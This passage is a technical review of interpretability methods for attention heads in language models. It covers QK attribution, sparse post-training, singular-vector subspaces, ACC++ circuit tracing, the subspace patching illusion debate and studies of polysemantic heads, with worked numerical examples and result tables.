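QK attribution explains a single attention score, but the attention pattern depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to look for important competing positions by hand.

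In the invented example, all three options share the "year" feature, but removing it from the key at "1945" alone would reduce that token's weight from 0.87 to 0.18. Editing only one key can therefore make a shared feature seem to separate the options when it doesn't. Comparing the terms at the chosen position with those at its strongest competitors, and repeating the edit at all of these positions, would show which features do separate them.

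*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) builds this comparison into how it scores components. It splits each attention score by earlier component instead of by trained feature, and ranks components by how much their contributions vary across positions, so a contribution that is the same at every position does not raise a component's rank.

### Error terms, labels and the number of pairs

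Errors on either the query or the key side reduce how much of the score the features explain. If the features capture 80% of what a head reads from each position, and the errors contribute in proportion, pairs of features account for only 64% of the score. An error term has no label and no inputs in the graph, so the trace stops there, as it did with the "correct answer" features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids autoencoders by finding low-rank parts of the query-key space directly.

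Feature labels can mislead as well. Researchers usually write them from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that these texts show when a feature is active but not what it does. A feature may change which tokens a token attends to, or how much attention it receives, without corresponding to any recognisable word. They therefore project each feature's direction through the next layer's query and key matrices, which requires no text. In the Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models they studied, the features' role in attention peaked in the middle layers.

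Jermyn and colleagues were working on reducing the number of pairs through "QK diagonalization", which trains separate features for queries and keys and lets each query feature interact only with its own key feature. A hundred features on each side would then give 100 terms instead of 10,000. They presented it as a promising direction and asked readers to treat the whole update like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

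### Training a model to use fewer edges

All these methods try to explain the attention that a model already has. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead continue training a finished model so that it uses far fewer attention edges. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so they add a gate to each edge:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big)$$

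Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the match between query and key into the probability that the gate is open ($G_{ij} = 1$) rather than closed ($G_{ij} = 0$). The gates act after the softmax and the remaining weights are not rescaled, so a head can close all its gates when there is no relevant information to retrieve, and it no longer needs an attention sink.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to the prediction loss staying at or below a target. The pressure to close gates grows while the loss is under the target and eases when the loss exceeds it. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

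| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses. These targets were slightly higher than the original losses, raising perplexity by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo, although the paper's abstract describes the original loss as kept. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) The sparse OLMo model largely kept the original's performance on standard benchmarks. Because the training sequences were short, it is unclear whether this also holds for long documents, where a model may need to fetch information from much further back.

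The sparse models had smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by patching and counted how many they needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across the tasks they plotted, which included indirect object identification, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

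Sparsity also makes it easier to find out which heads contribute to an edge in an attribution graph. Draye and colleagues worked with cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2, so the features could be many layers apart. They computed an edge's total strength with and without one component blocked, and took the difference as that component's share, instead of listing the paths. Doing this for every component is slow, but one with a closed gate must have a share of zero and can be skipped. This cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads, and 3.4 times fewer heads, to account for 90% of an edge's strength.

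On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the connection from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. The queries of these five heads depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens, and their keys depended mainly on "opposite" and "large" features.

Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), but the results agree only partly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features that mattered were in the query. Turning them down there made the model offer synonyms of "small", such as "faible", and turning down "adjective" features in the key had a similar but weaker effect. In the sparse GPT-2, the "opposite" features acted through the key. The prompts and models differ, so both results may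 be right.

Extra training may also change how a model solves a task, because the term that keeps the predictions similar does not force the model to keep the same heads in the same roles. A circuit found in the sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which a researcher can test by patching the corresponding heads in the original.

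## Finding the low-rank subspaces through which heads communicate

Pairs of features explain an attention score in readable terms, but they require a trained dictionary, and the trace stops wherever the dictionary's error terms are large. Researchers can instead take directions from the head's own weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the query-key matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{n} \sigma_n\, u_n w_n^{\top}$$

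Each piece pairs a direction $u_n$ on the query side with a direction $w_n$ on the key side, and the singular value $\sigma_n$ sets its strength. The query-side directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the key-side directions. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 pieces, because its matrix has rank at most 64. The attention score becomes

$$\sqrt{d_k}\, s_{ij} = \sum_{n} \sigma_n\, (x_i \cdot u_n)(w_n \cdot x_j)$$

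This sum is exact. Each query direction interacts only with its own key direction, so there are 64 terms instead of the roughly 10,000 that pairs of features produce. However, the singular directions are unlabeled and may not mean anything.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) used SVD to find low-rank subspaces through which heads communicate. In GPT-2, one three-dimensional subspace indexes the items in a list by position. The model has trouble copying the right item when this subspace holds many of them, which helps explain why its answers depend on the order of the list.

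### Which directions a head uses

*Talking Heads* chose one or two singular directions by hand in each case. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, proposed an automatic rule. They compute all 64 terms for one pair of positions, treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and treat the rest as signal. Suppose a head had only eight terms: 9, 5, 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −2.5. The last six sum to −0.5, so they count as noise, and the signal is the 9 and the 5.

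They applied the rule to 256 indirect object prompts, wherever a head gave more than half its attention to a single token other than the first. The signal usually had 20 or fewer directions, and often two or three. The number of directions fits what each head does. Previous-token head 4.11 used mainly one direction, and S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six, largely the same ones on every prompt. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected for a head that compares whole tokens.

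The rule itself produces some of this sparsity. If 64 random terms from a standard normal distribution added up to 8, the rule would keep only four or five of them. The reuse of the same directions across prompts is better evidence, because random terms would not produce it.

Franco and Crovella trace a circuit by measuring how much of each earlier head's output lies along the signal directions. When they used all 64 directions, many heads seemed to contribute to the name movers' queries, and the known S-inhibition heads did not stand out. When they used only the signal directions, head 8.6 stood out for both name movers they examined, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for name mover 9.9. They also traced the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had not tested, and found that very early heads write the relevant information to the indirect object's position.

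Removing a head's signal from the residual stream lowered the logit difference for almost every connection tested, and doubling the signal raised it. The edits were small, with a cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors generally above 0.999. But the trace only partly matched the known circuit from Wang and colleagues. Even when the trace was limited to the most frequent connections, 52% of its heads were in that circuit, and it recovered 69% of the circuit's heads.

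### Attention-causal communication

Because tokens compete for a head's attention, Franco and Crovella (2025) use a counterfactual method called ACC in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Given a head and a pair of tokens, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended from one token to the other if those components had not written to that subspace.

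Softmax makes this search difficult, so Franco and Crovella replace it with relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the others:

$$\rho_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{j' \le i,\; j' \neq j} s_{ij'}$$

If a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention $\rho_{ij}$ must be positive. This is because $e^{s_{ij}}$ then exceeds the average of the other tokens' exponentiated scores, which is at least the exponential of their average score. So removing enough signal to bring $\rho_{ij}$ down to zero leaves the token with at most an equal share.

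Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into contributions from singular directions and from earlier components. The search has two steps:

1. Find the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the total relative attention. These directions span the subspace.
2. Find the smallest set of components whose contributions within that subspace add up to the same total.

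Both steps use a single forward pass, with no second prompt. Franco and Crovella found task-specific signals and also control signals that produce attention sinks. On the indirect object task, the control signals were at the attended token in GPT-2 and at the attending token in Gemma-2 2B.

Relative attention, the chosen token's score minus the average of the other tokens' scores, can make the search remove far more than it needs to. Suppose the chosen token has a score of 6, a competitor has 5, and three irrelevant tokens have −5 each. The chosen token gets 73% of the attention. Lowering its score by 2.4 reduces that to an equal share of 20%, because most of the attention moves to the competitor. But its relative attention is 8.5, because the irrelevant tokens pull down the average, so the search keeps adding signals until they account for all 8.5.

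### What ACC++ changes

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ACC++, which uses the real softmax. ACC++ also chooses components and directions together instead of separately, so each candidate signal is one component's output along one singular direction. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the 118 earlier components give 7,552 candidates on the query side alone.

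ACC++ ranks the candidates with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a gradual change instead of using it at one point. It then removes the highest-ranked candidate, recomputes the attention weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit. ACC++ builds the whole circuit by working backwards from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It first adjusts the token vectors to account for biases and rotary position embeddings, so one matrix per head still gives the correct scores.

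The table shows the average size of the graphs for the indirect object task.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Across all three tasks, Franco and colleagues found that the new graphs had 1.6 to 15 times fewer nodes and 2 to 115 times fewer edges. This is a wider range than their description of the graphs as two to ten times smaller.

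A smaller graph can also leave out real causes. If a head needs two signals together, like the AND circuit in the first section, removing the stronger one may be enough to break the attention. The search then stops without listing the weaker one. The threshold also affects which causes are left out, and Franco and colleagues set it with a heuristic. The graph also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

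Most of the signals use only one singular direction, which makes them easier to describe. For each signal, a language model wrote a short description from the token pairs on which the signal was strongest, and a language-model judge tested whether the description fitted those pairs better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing shows only that a description does better than chance, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive, not conclusive.

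### One head, different signals

ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so it can show differences that averaging would hide. In GPT-2 Small, the indirect object circuits formed two groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the sentence.

In GPT-2 Small, name mover 9.9 accounts for much of the difference between prompts where the indirect object is the second name and prompts where it is the first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, this signal doesn't apply, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Head 9.9 does the same job in both formats, but the signals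 it receives point in partly opposite directions.

Translated prompts gave a similar result in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, although they shared many components. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with the syntactic distance between the languages, but this is based on only six pairs from four languages.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, also argue that one head can have several functions. They train a mask that scales each singular direction between 0 and 1, rewarding it for leaving the model's predictions unchanged and penalising it for every direction it keeps. On the indirect object task, only a few directions in the name movers mattered, and different directions had different functions. Unlike ACC++, which describes a single prompt, the mask describes the whole task.

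### Do singular directions match features?

These methods assume that singular directions correspond to features the model uses. That isn't obvious, since features, unlike singular directions, need not be at right angles to each other. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a toy model where they could observe the features directly. The model compressed 20 features into ten dimensions. They also trained an attention head to attend when one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The trained head had one large singular value, and its two directions matched the two chosen features. Those features had also moved to right angles with all the others.

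They then proved when this should happen. If $x_1$ is the query feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can appear in the query token, the trained head's query-side direction is

$$u_1 \propto (XX^{\top})^{-1} x_1$$

The key side has the same form. The singular direction matches the feature's direction exactly if the features spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise it tilts away from overlapping features. For example, with two features in two dimensions and a cosine similarity of 0.6 between them, the singular direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own feature and 0 with the other. It still detects the right feature, but a researcher who took it for the feature's direction would be about 37 degrees off.

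The alignment also held with 20 pairs of features, drawn from 100 features in 50 dimensions. The training targets gave each pair a different strength, which makes the pairs easier for SVD to separate. Pairs of equal strength would be a harder test, because when two singular values are equal, SVD can return any rotation of their directions.

Nobody can observe the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested whether a few singular directions account for most of each attention score, as they should if the directions match features. They report that this holds in both models. The result is consistent with such a match, but it is weaker evidence than the toy model's results, because scores could be sparse for other reasons, including the rule that selects the terms.

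### Finding the subspace for a chosen feature

Contrastive covariance, the method of Lee and colleagues, doesn't need this assumption. The researcher starts with a feature, such as the category of a word, and collects many queries. For each query $q$ there are two kinds of key: $k^+$ matches the query on that feature, and $k^-$ does not. Everything else should be the same on average. The difference between the two average products is

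$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\big]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two entries, colour and size, each either 1 or −1. The matched key has the query's colour, the unmatched key has the opposite colour, and both keys have the same random size. The average query–key outer product has a 1 in the colour–colour cell for matched keys and a −1 there for unmatched keys. All other cells average to zero, so the difference $\Delta C$ has a single non-zero entry, 2, which isolates colour. In a real head, the feature may lie in any direction, and an SVD of $\Delta C$ recovers its query-side and key-side directions.

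Lee and colleagues checked this on an artificial task. A single attention head had to find one of 16 items by matching two hidden variables, then report the item's label. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered how many dimensions each variable used. Swapping two items' keys within both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping them within random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

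With too few dimensions, the variables overlapped and the method no longer recovered their sizes. Even with enough dimensions, the head sometimes split a variable into independent parts, so the feature a researcher defines may not be the unit the model uses.

They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, in which some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. The method found one direction each for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Swapping keys within the five-dimensional subspace spanned by these directions moved attention from an item in the requested category to an item outside that category, and did so much more than swapping keys within a random subspace. It did not move all the attention, so these heads must use other information too.

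The second case was a list of objects in boxes and a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" The model can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the object's name. To isolate place, Lee and colleagues shuffled the same objects across prompts and always asked about the same one. To isolate the name, they compared prompts that differed only in which object they named. The place subspace usually had two or three dimensions, and the name subspace nine or ten. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

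They also split the query into a place part, a name part and a remainder, which divides each attention score into the same three parts. In their example, the remainder still contributed to the scores. If the place and name subspaces overlap, the split depends on which part is removed first, because the overlap is counted in that part.

Contrastive covariance gives a subspace with a known meaning, but only for a feature the researcher chose to test. ACC++ finds directions without requiring that choice, so the researcher has to label them afterwards. A researcher could use ACC++ to find which direction mattered on a prompt, guess what it means, and build matched and unmatched pairs to test that guess.

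### The subspace patching illusion

The swaps above change a subspace and observe what follows. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can mislead, because patching a subspace can change the output through a direction the model doesn't normally use. To patch a single direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher moves run B's activation along $v$ until its projection matches run A's:

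$$a_B' = a_B + \big(v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B\big)\, v$$

Their toy example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is the third plus twice the second. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third. The table shows the results of patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$.

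| What the patch replaces | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second values | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the halfway direction produces the right answer, but through a mechanism that normal runs don't use. The first value differs between the runs, so the projection differs too. The patch spreads this difference over both values and activates the second, which is zero in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call the first value's direction disconnected and the second's dormant.

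They expect such pairs to be common in the hidden layers of MLPs, which have many more dimensions than the layer writes to the residual stream. On the indirect object task, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it gives the desired answer. They found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They found the same effect in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can successfully edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

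### The reply

Several developers of distributed alignment search replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object to the word "illusion" and regard the results as facts about distributed representations. They mainly criticize the test for illusions, which splits a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't. A direction counts as illusory if patching only the first part has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction.

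Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third value in the toy network, which is clearly the correct answer. Patching along the part that the output reads, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects it.

This counterexample depends on a scaling choice. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of only 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5, so the test no longer rejects the third value. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the original code rescales the vectors and that this makes the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem. Even with rescaling, the test still doesn't work here, because the halfway direction also passes. The network has only one output, so the part of a direction that affects the output always points the same way.

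Their general point still holds. Inputs naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a real representation will often have a part that the layer ignores. Finding such a part doesn't show that a direction is illusory.

They also question the size of the effect in real models. Patching the MLP directions on the indirect object task produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured the change in logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. The example is therefore less striking, but a researcher who reports only logit differences could still make the mistake.

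Part of the disagreement is about the aim. A direction that can control the answer is useful for steering a model, whichever route its effect takes. But explaining why a head attended to a token requires knowing which route the model uses without intervention.

### Checks for a subspace claim

Singular directions avoid part of this problem because they aren't trained to produce a desired answer, and a head reads every direction with a non-zero singular value. But Makelov and colleagues also describe the illusion as two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, and the effects of singular directions can cancel too. Suppose an earlier head adds 5 to an attention score along one singular direction and subtracts 5 along another. Its total effect is zero, but ACC++ treats the two directions as separate candidates and could list the first as a cause of the attention.

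Several checks help to catch such errors:

- Patch or remove the whole component as well. If only the subspace has an effect, the rest of the component may normally cancel it.
- Compare the patched activation with activations from ordinary runs. In the toy network, a second value of 2 would give the illusion away, because that value is otherwise always zero.
- Patch only the part of the direction that later layers read, rescaled to length 1. A large drop in the effect is a warning, but not proof of an illusion.
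- Count how often the patch produces the predicted answer or attention target, in addition to measuring the logit difference.
- Look for independent evidence that the information passes through that place. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction that faithfully encodes the position of the names, using what earlier work had shown about the circuit. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP.

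## Checking whether a head does the same thing on other text

A subspace can pass all of these checks and still describe what a head does on only one kind of prompt. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is a negative name mover in the indirect object circuit, where it lowers the logit of the name it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied the same head across the whole training distribution and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that prediction. This rule explains 76.9% of the head's impact and why several studies of narrow tasks found heads that favoured the wrong answer. The label "negative name mover" was accurate for sentences about John and Mary, but researchers could not have used it to predict what the head does in text without names.

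### From examples to a tested rule

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present an interactive tool from Anthropic for studying heads on ordinary text, and use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A check of this kind has four steps:

1. Collect ordinary text on which the head attends strongly, and note which tokens attend to which. A high weight on an attention sink means little, so it helps to rank pairs of tokens by the size of what the head writes.
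2. Compute the same scores for every head, such as how closely its attention resembles that of an induction head. Heads with extreme scores are often the easiest to interpret.
3. Write short sentences that vary one detail, and see whether the attention changes with it.
4. Write down a rule and test it on new inputs, including some where the head should not attend.

A score can miss behavior similar to what it measures. The induction score, for example, is the average weight a head gives to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which the induction score does not count because "gleam" has not appeared before. The head matches the vowel sound at the end of the line instead of the token, then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

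A rule describing a head's attention can be wrong because the head may not follow the rule on inputs where it applies, or because the head may attend strongly on inputs where the rule does not apply. The prompts in a patching study usually test only for the first failure, because the researcher built all of them to fit the task.

### One head with three jobs

An earlier study had found that an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that this head does three unrelated things:

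- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break. This is the behaviour that the earlier study described.
- The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokenizer splits a long word such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

Different tokens can produce similar activations, so the head might have been doing the same computation in all three behaviours. To check, the researchers took the pairs of tokens with the largest head outputs and ran a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. The researchers use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because a direction with high variance may not affect the attention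 score.

For tokens that make up a year, the attention score came mainly from a feature for "1" in the key and a feature for the three-digit ending in the query. This suggested a rule that covered every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers then tried different years in one fixed prompt, and the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A rule based on a few well-known dates would have seemed correct but failed for 1990. Neither the examples nor the features had revealed this limit, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it.

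### The multiple-choice head

Luger and colleagues also returned to a head from the earlier work on multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the head attends to the option the model has marked as correct. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. Its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what it was doing, and PCA produced one continuous cloud.

Splitting the attention scores into pairs of features was more informative. The researchers looked at a multiple-choice question, some code for classifying sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the query features represented that the model was about to produce some content, and the key features marked that content as relevant. The head then copied information from the attended position. It therefore seems to select relevant content in general, including the answer to a multiple-choice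 question.

However, each example used a different set of features, so the head might have many separate jobs that happen to look alike. To test this, the researchers compared the features' directions after the head's key weights had transformed them:

$$\cos(W_K d_a,\; W_K d_b)$$

The features closest to "correct answer" by this measure were other signs of relevant content, even though their original directions were almost at right angles to its direction. The query weights gave a similar result, so the head seems to treat these features as versions of the same thing. For the line-width head's year behaviour, by contrast, the closest features were all about years.

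Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one function, but they checked only a handful of examples and say their description is too imprecise to validate. The phrase "relevant content" could describe almost any token the head attends to. A testable rule would have to identify the relevant token before anyone looked at where the head attends.

### Finding the foreign city

In the third case, a precise rule describes a head's attention well on controlled sentences but poorly on ordinary text. The head is in the middle layers and attends mostly between places, people and sports teams. In a sentence written for the test, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. This suggested that the head attends to the item that does not belong.

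The researchers generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed all were in one country, although one was foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four 98% of the time. A random choice would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

After subtracting the averages across countries and across cities, the researchers found that a country's query in this head had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of cities in other countries. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. The head apparently lowers the scores of the country's own cities rather than raising those of foreign cities, and softmax then moves the attention to the city that remains.

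But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text do not fit. Some have nothing to do with places, and others mention places from a single region with no odd one out. In one passage, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The passage is about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a". The later head then read those features, an example of K-composition. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27. A mismatch between countries therefore explains part of the attention from "Ivory", but something else about Ivory Coast probably matters too.

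The 98% measures how reliably the head follows the rule in sentences that fit it, not how much of the head's attention in ordinary text the rule explains. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

### A many-purpose head in a four-layer model

Researchers had already found a head with several behaviours in a much smaller model, which had four attention layers and no MLPs. Head 1.4 attended to recent tokens in some parts of a prompt and acted as an induction head in others. To see what else it did, they classified about five million rows of attention from 5,000 training prompts, one row for each attending position. They assigned a row to a category only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its weight, and many rows fitted no category. Attention to recent tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by attention to the tokens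 that mark where a text starts or ends.

They also tested whether the model's predictions depend on each behaviour. At the position where the behaviour occurred, they replaced the head's attention pattern with one that attends only to the start token.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, intact | Correct top prediction, pattern replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
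| Attending to a line with deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

Replacing the pattern at other positions had little effect. The prompts came from three narrow code templates, so the percentages may not hold for code in general. A similar test on the line-width head would show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku relies on that head's attention within years and long words.

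### Is a head the right unit?

A head with several unrelated behaviours is called polysemantic. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic. It described each head by only the ten features most closely tied to its weights, so a head with one dominant role could have other roles that the study missed.

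Conversely, several heads can carry out one behaviour together. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with MLP layers, which seem to represent more features than they have neurons. In a toy model, two heads can implement five separate behaviours.

Unlike a neuron, a head can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a head might write $(1, 0)$ when it processes a year and $(0, 1)$ when it processes a split word. A later component that reads only the first entry would respond to years and ignore split words, without help from any other head. A neuron can write along only one direction, so later components need the output of other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head's jobs also involve other heads.

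The evidence for attention superposition in real models is mostly indirect. Jermyn and colleagues count the poorer results of their single-head transcoders as moderate evidence for it. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are considered together.

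### Four ways to split an attention layer

If heads are the wrong unit, researchers need another way to divide the layer. Four methods take different parts of it apart:

| Method | What it splits | What it keeps from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The vector that the layer writes | The heads and their attention patterns |
| Multi-token transcoder | The content that the layer moves | The attention patterns, in new combinations |
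| Low-rank sparse attention | The whole layer, including where it attends | Only the output, which the new layer learns to match |
| Parameter decomposition | The weight matrices | The architecture and, in some versions, the exact sum of the weights |

**Attention-output autoencoders** are the easiest to train because they need activations from only one position at a time. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes autoencoders that often recovered more than 80% of the model's loss with fewer than 20 active features on average. Most of the features its researchers inspected were interpretable.

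Autoencoder features have corrected a detail of the indirect object circuit. Researchers had thought that the signal about the repeated name's position encoded the distance between its two mentions. The features in layer 5 instead depended on whether the name first appeared before or after "and". A test without the autoencoder replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from sentences that had different names and extra filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its logit difference, measured relative to setting those outputs to zero. When only "and" was changed to "alongside", it kept about 43%. Most of the signal in layer 5 came from induction head 5.5, whose attention pattern looks like induction in either case, so studying that head alone would have missed the distinction.

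An autoencoder shows what a layer wrote, but not why its heads attended where they did. Each head's share of a feature also varies from prompt to prompt. Jermyn and colleagues added autoencoder features to attribution graphs and found them only moderately useful, because many were similar to features already in the graphs or were easy to guess.

**Multi-token transcoders** model the movement between positions as well. Each feature has an activation $f_a(j)$ at the source position $j$ and a fixed set of weights $m_{ah}$ on the original heads. The layer's predicted output at position $i$, leaving out constants, is

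$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_a d_a \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h m_{ah}\, A^h_{ij} \Big) f_a(j)$$

The inner bracket combines the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the feature, so a researcher can see where the feature reads and where it writes. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads, often with almost identical weights. The method takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain how they arise.

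**Low-rank sparse attention**, or Lorsa, learns new attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads that each read and write along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 heads replaced the 12 in each layer, with 64 active at each token. In an automated test of interpretability against autoencoders, Lorsa did better in six comparisons, worse in three, and tied in 15.

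In Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

About 25% of the learned units in He and colleagues' analysis draw on several original heads. For example, one unit that handles induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 in Pythia-160M. Both heads already perform induction, so this case would not meet Luger and colleagues' standard for attention superposition.

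Because Lorsa learns its own queries and keys, it could match a layer's output while computing attention differently. Its heads are also not fully independent, because groups of them share query and key weights. Performance dropped when He and colleagues made the queries and keys smaller, so they kept the original size and shared the weights instead. In Pythia-160M, the 6,000 heads have only 96 separate QK circuits per layer. Most of the Lorsa heads were inactive, and an early search for heads that change each other's queries or keys failed.

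### Splitting the weights

**Parameter decomposition** divides the weights directly. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. During training, an adversary fully or partly removes the other pieces in whatever combination does the most damage. The method learns pieces that keep the output close to the original despite these removals. This makes it harder to explain each prompt with pieces invented for that prompt alone.

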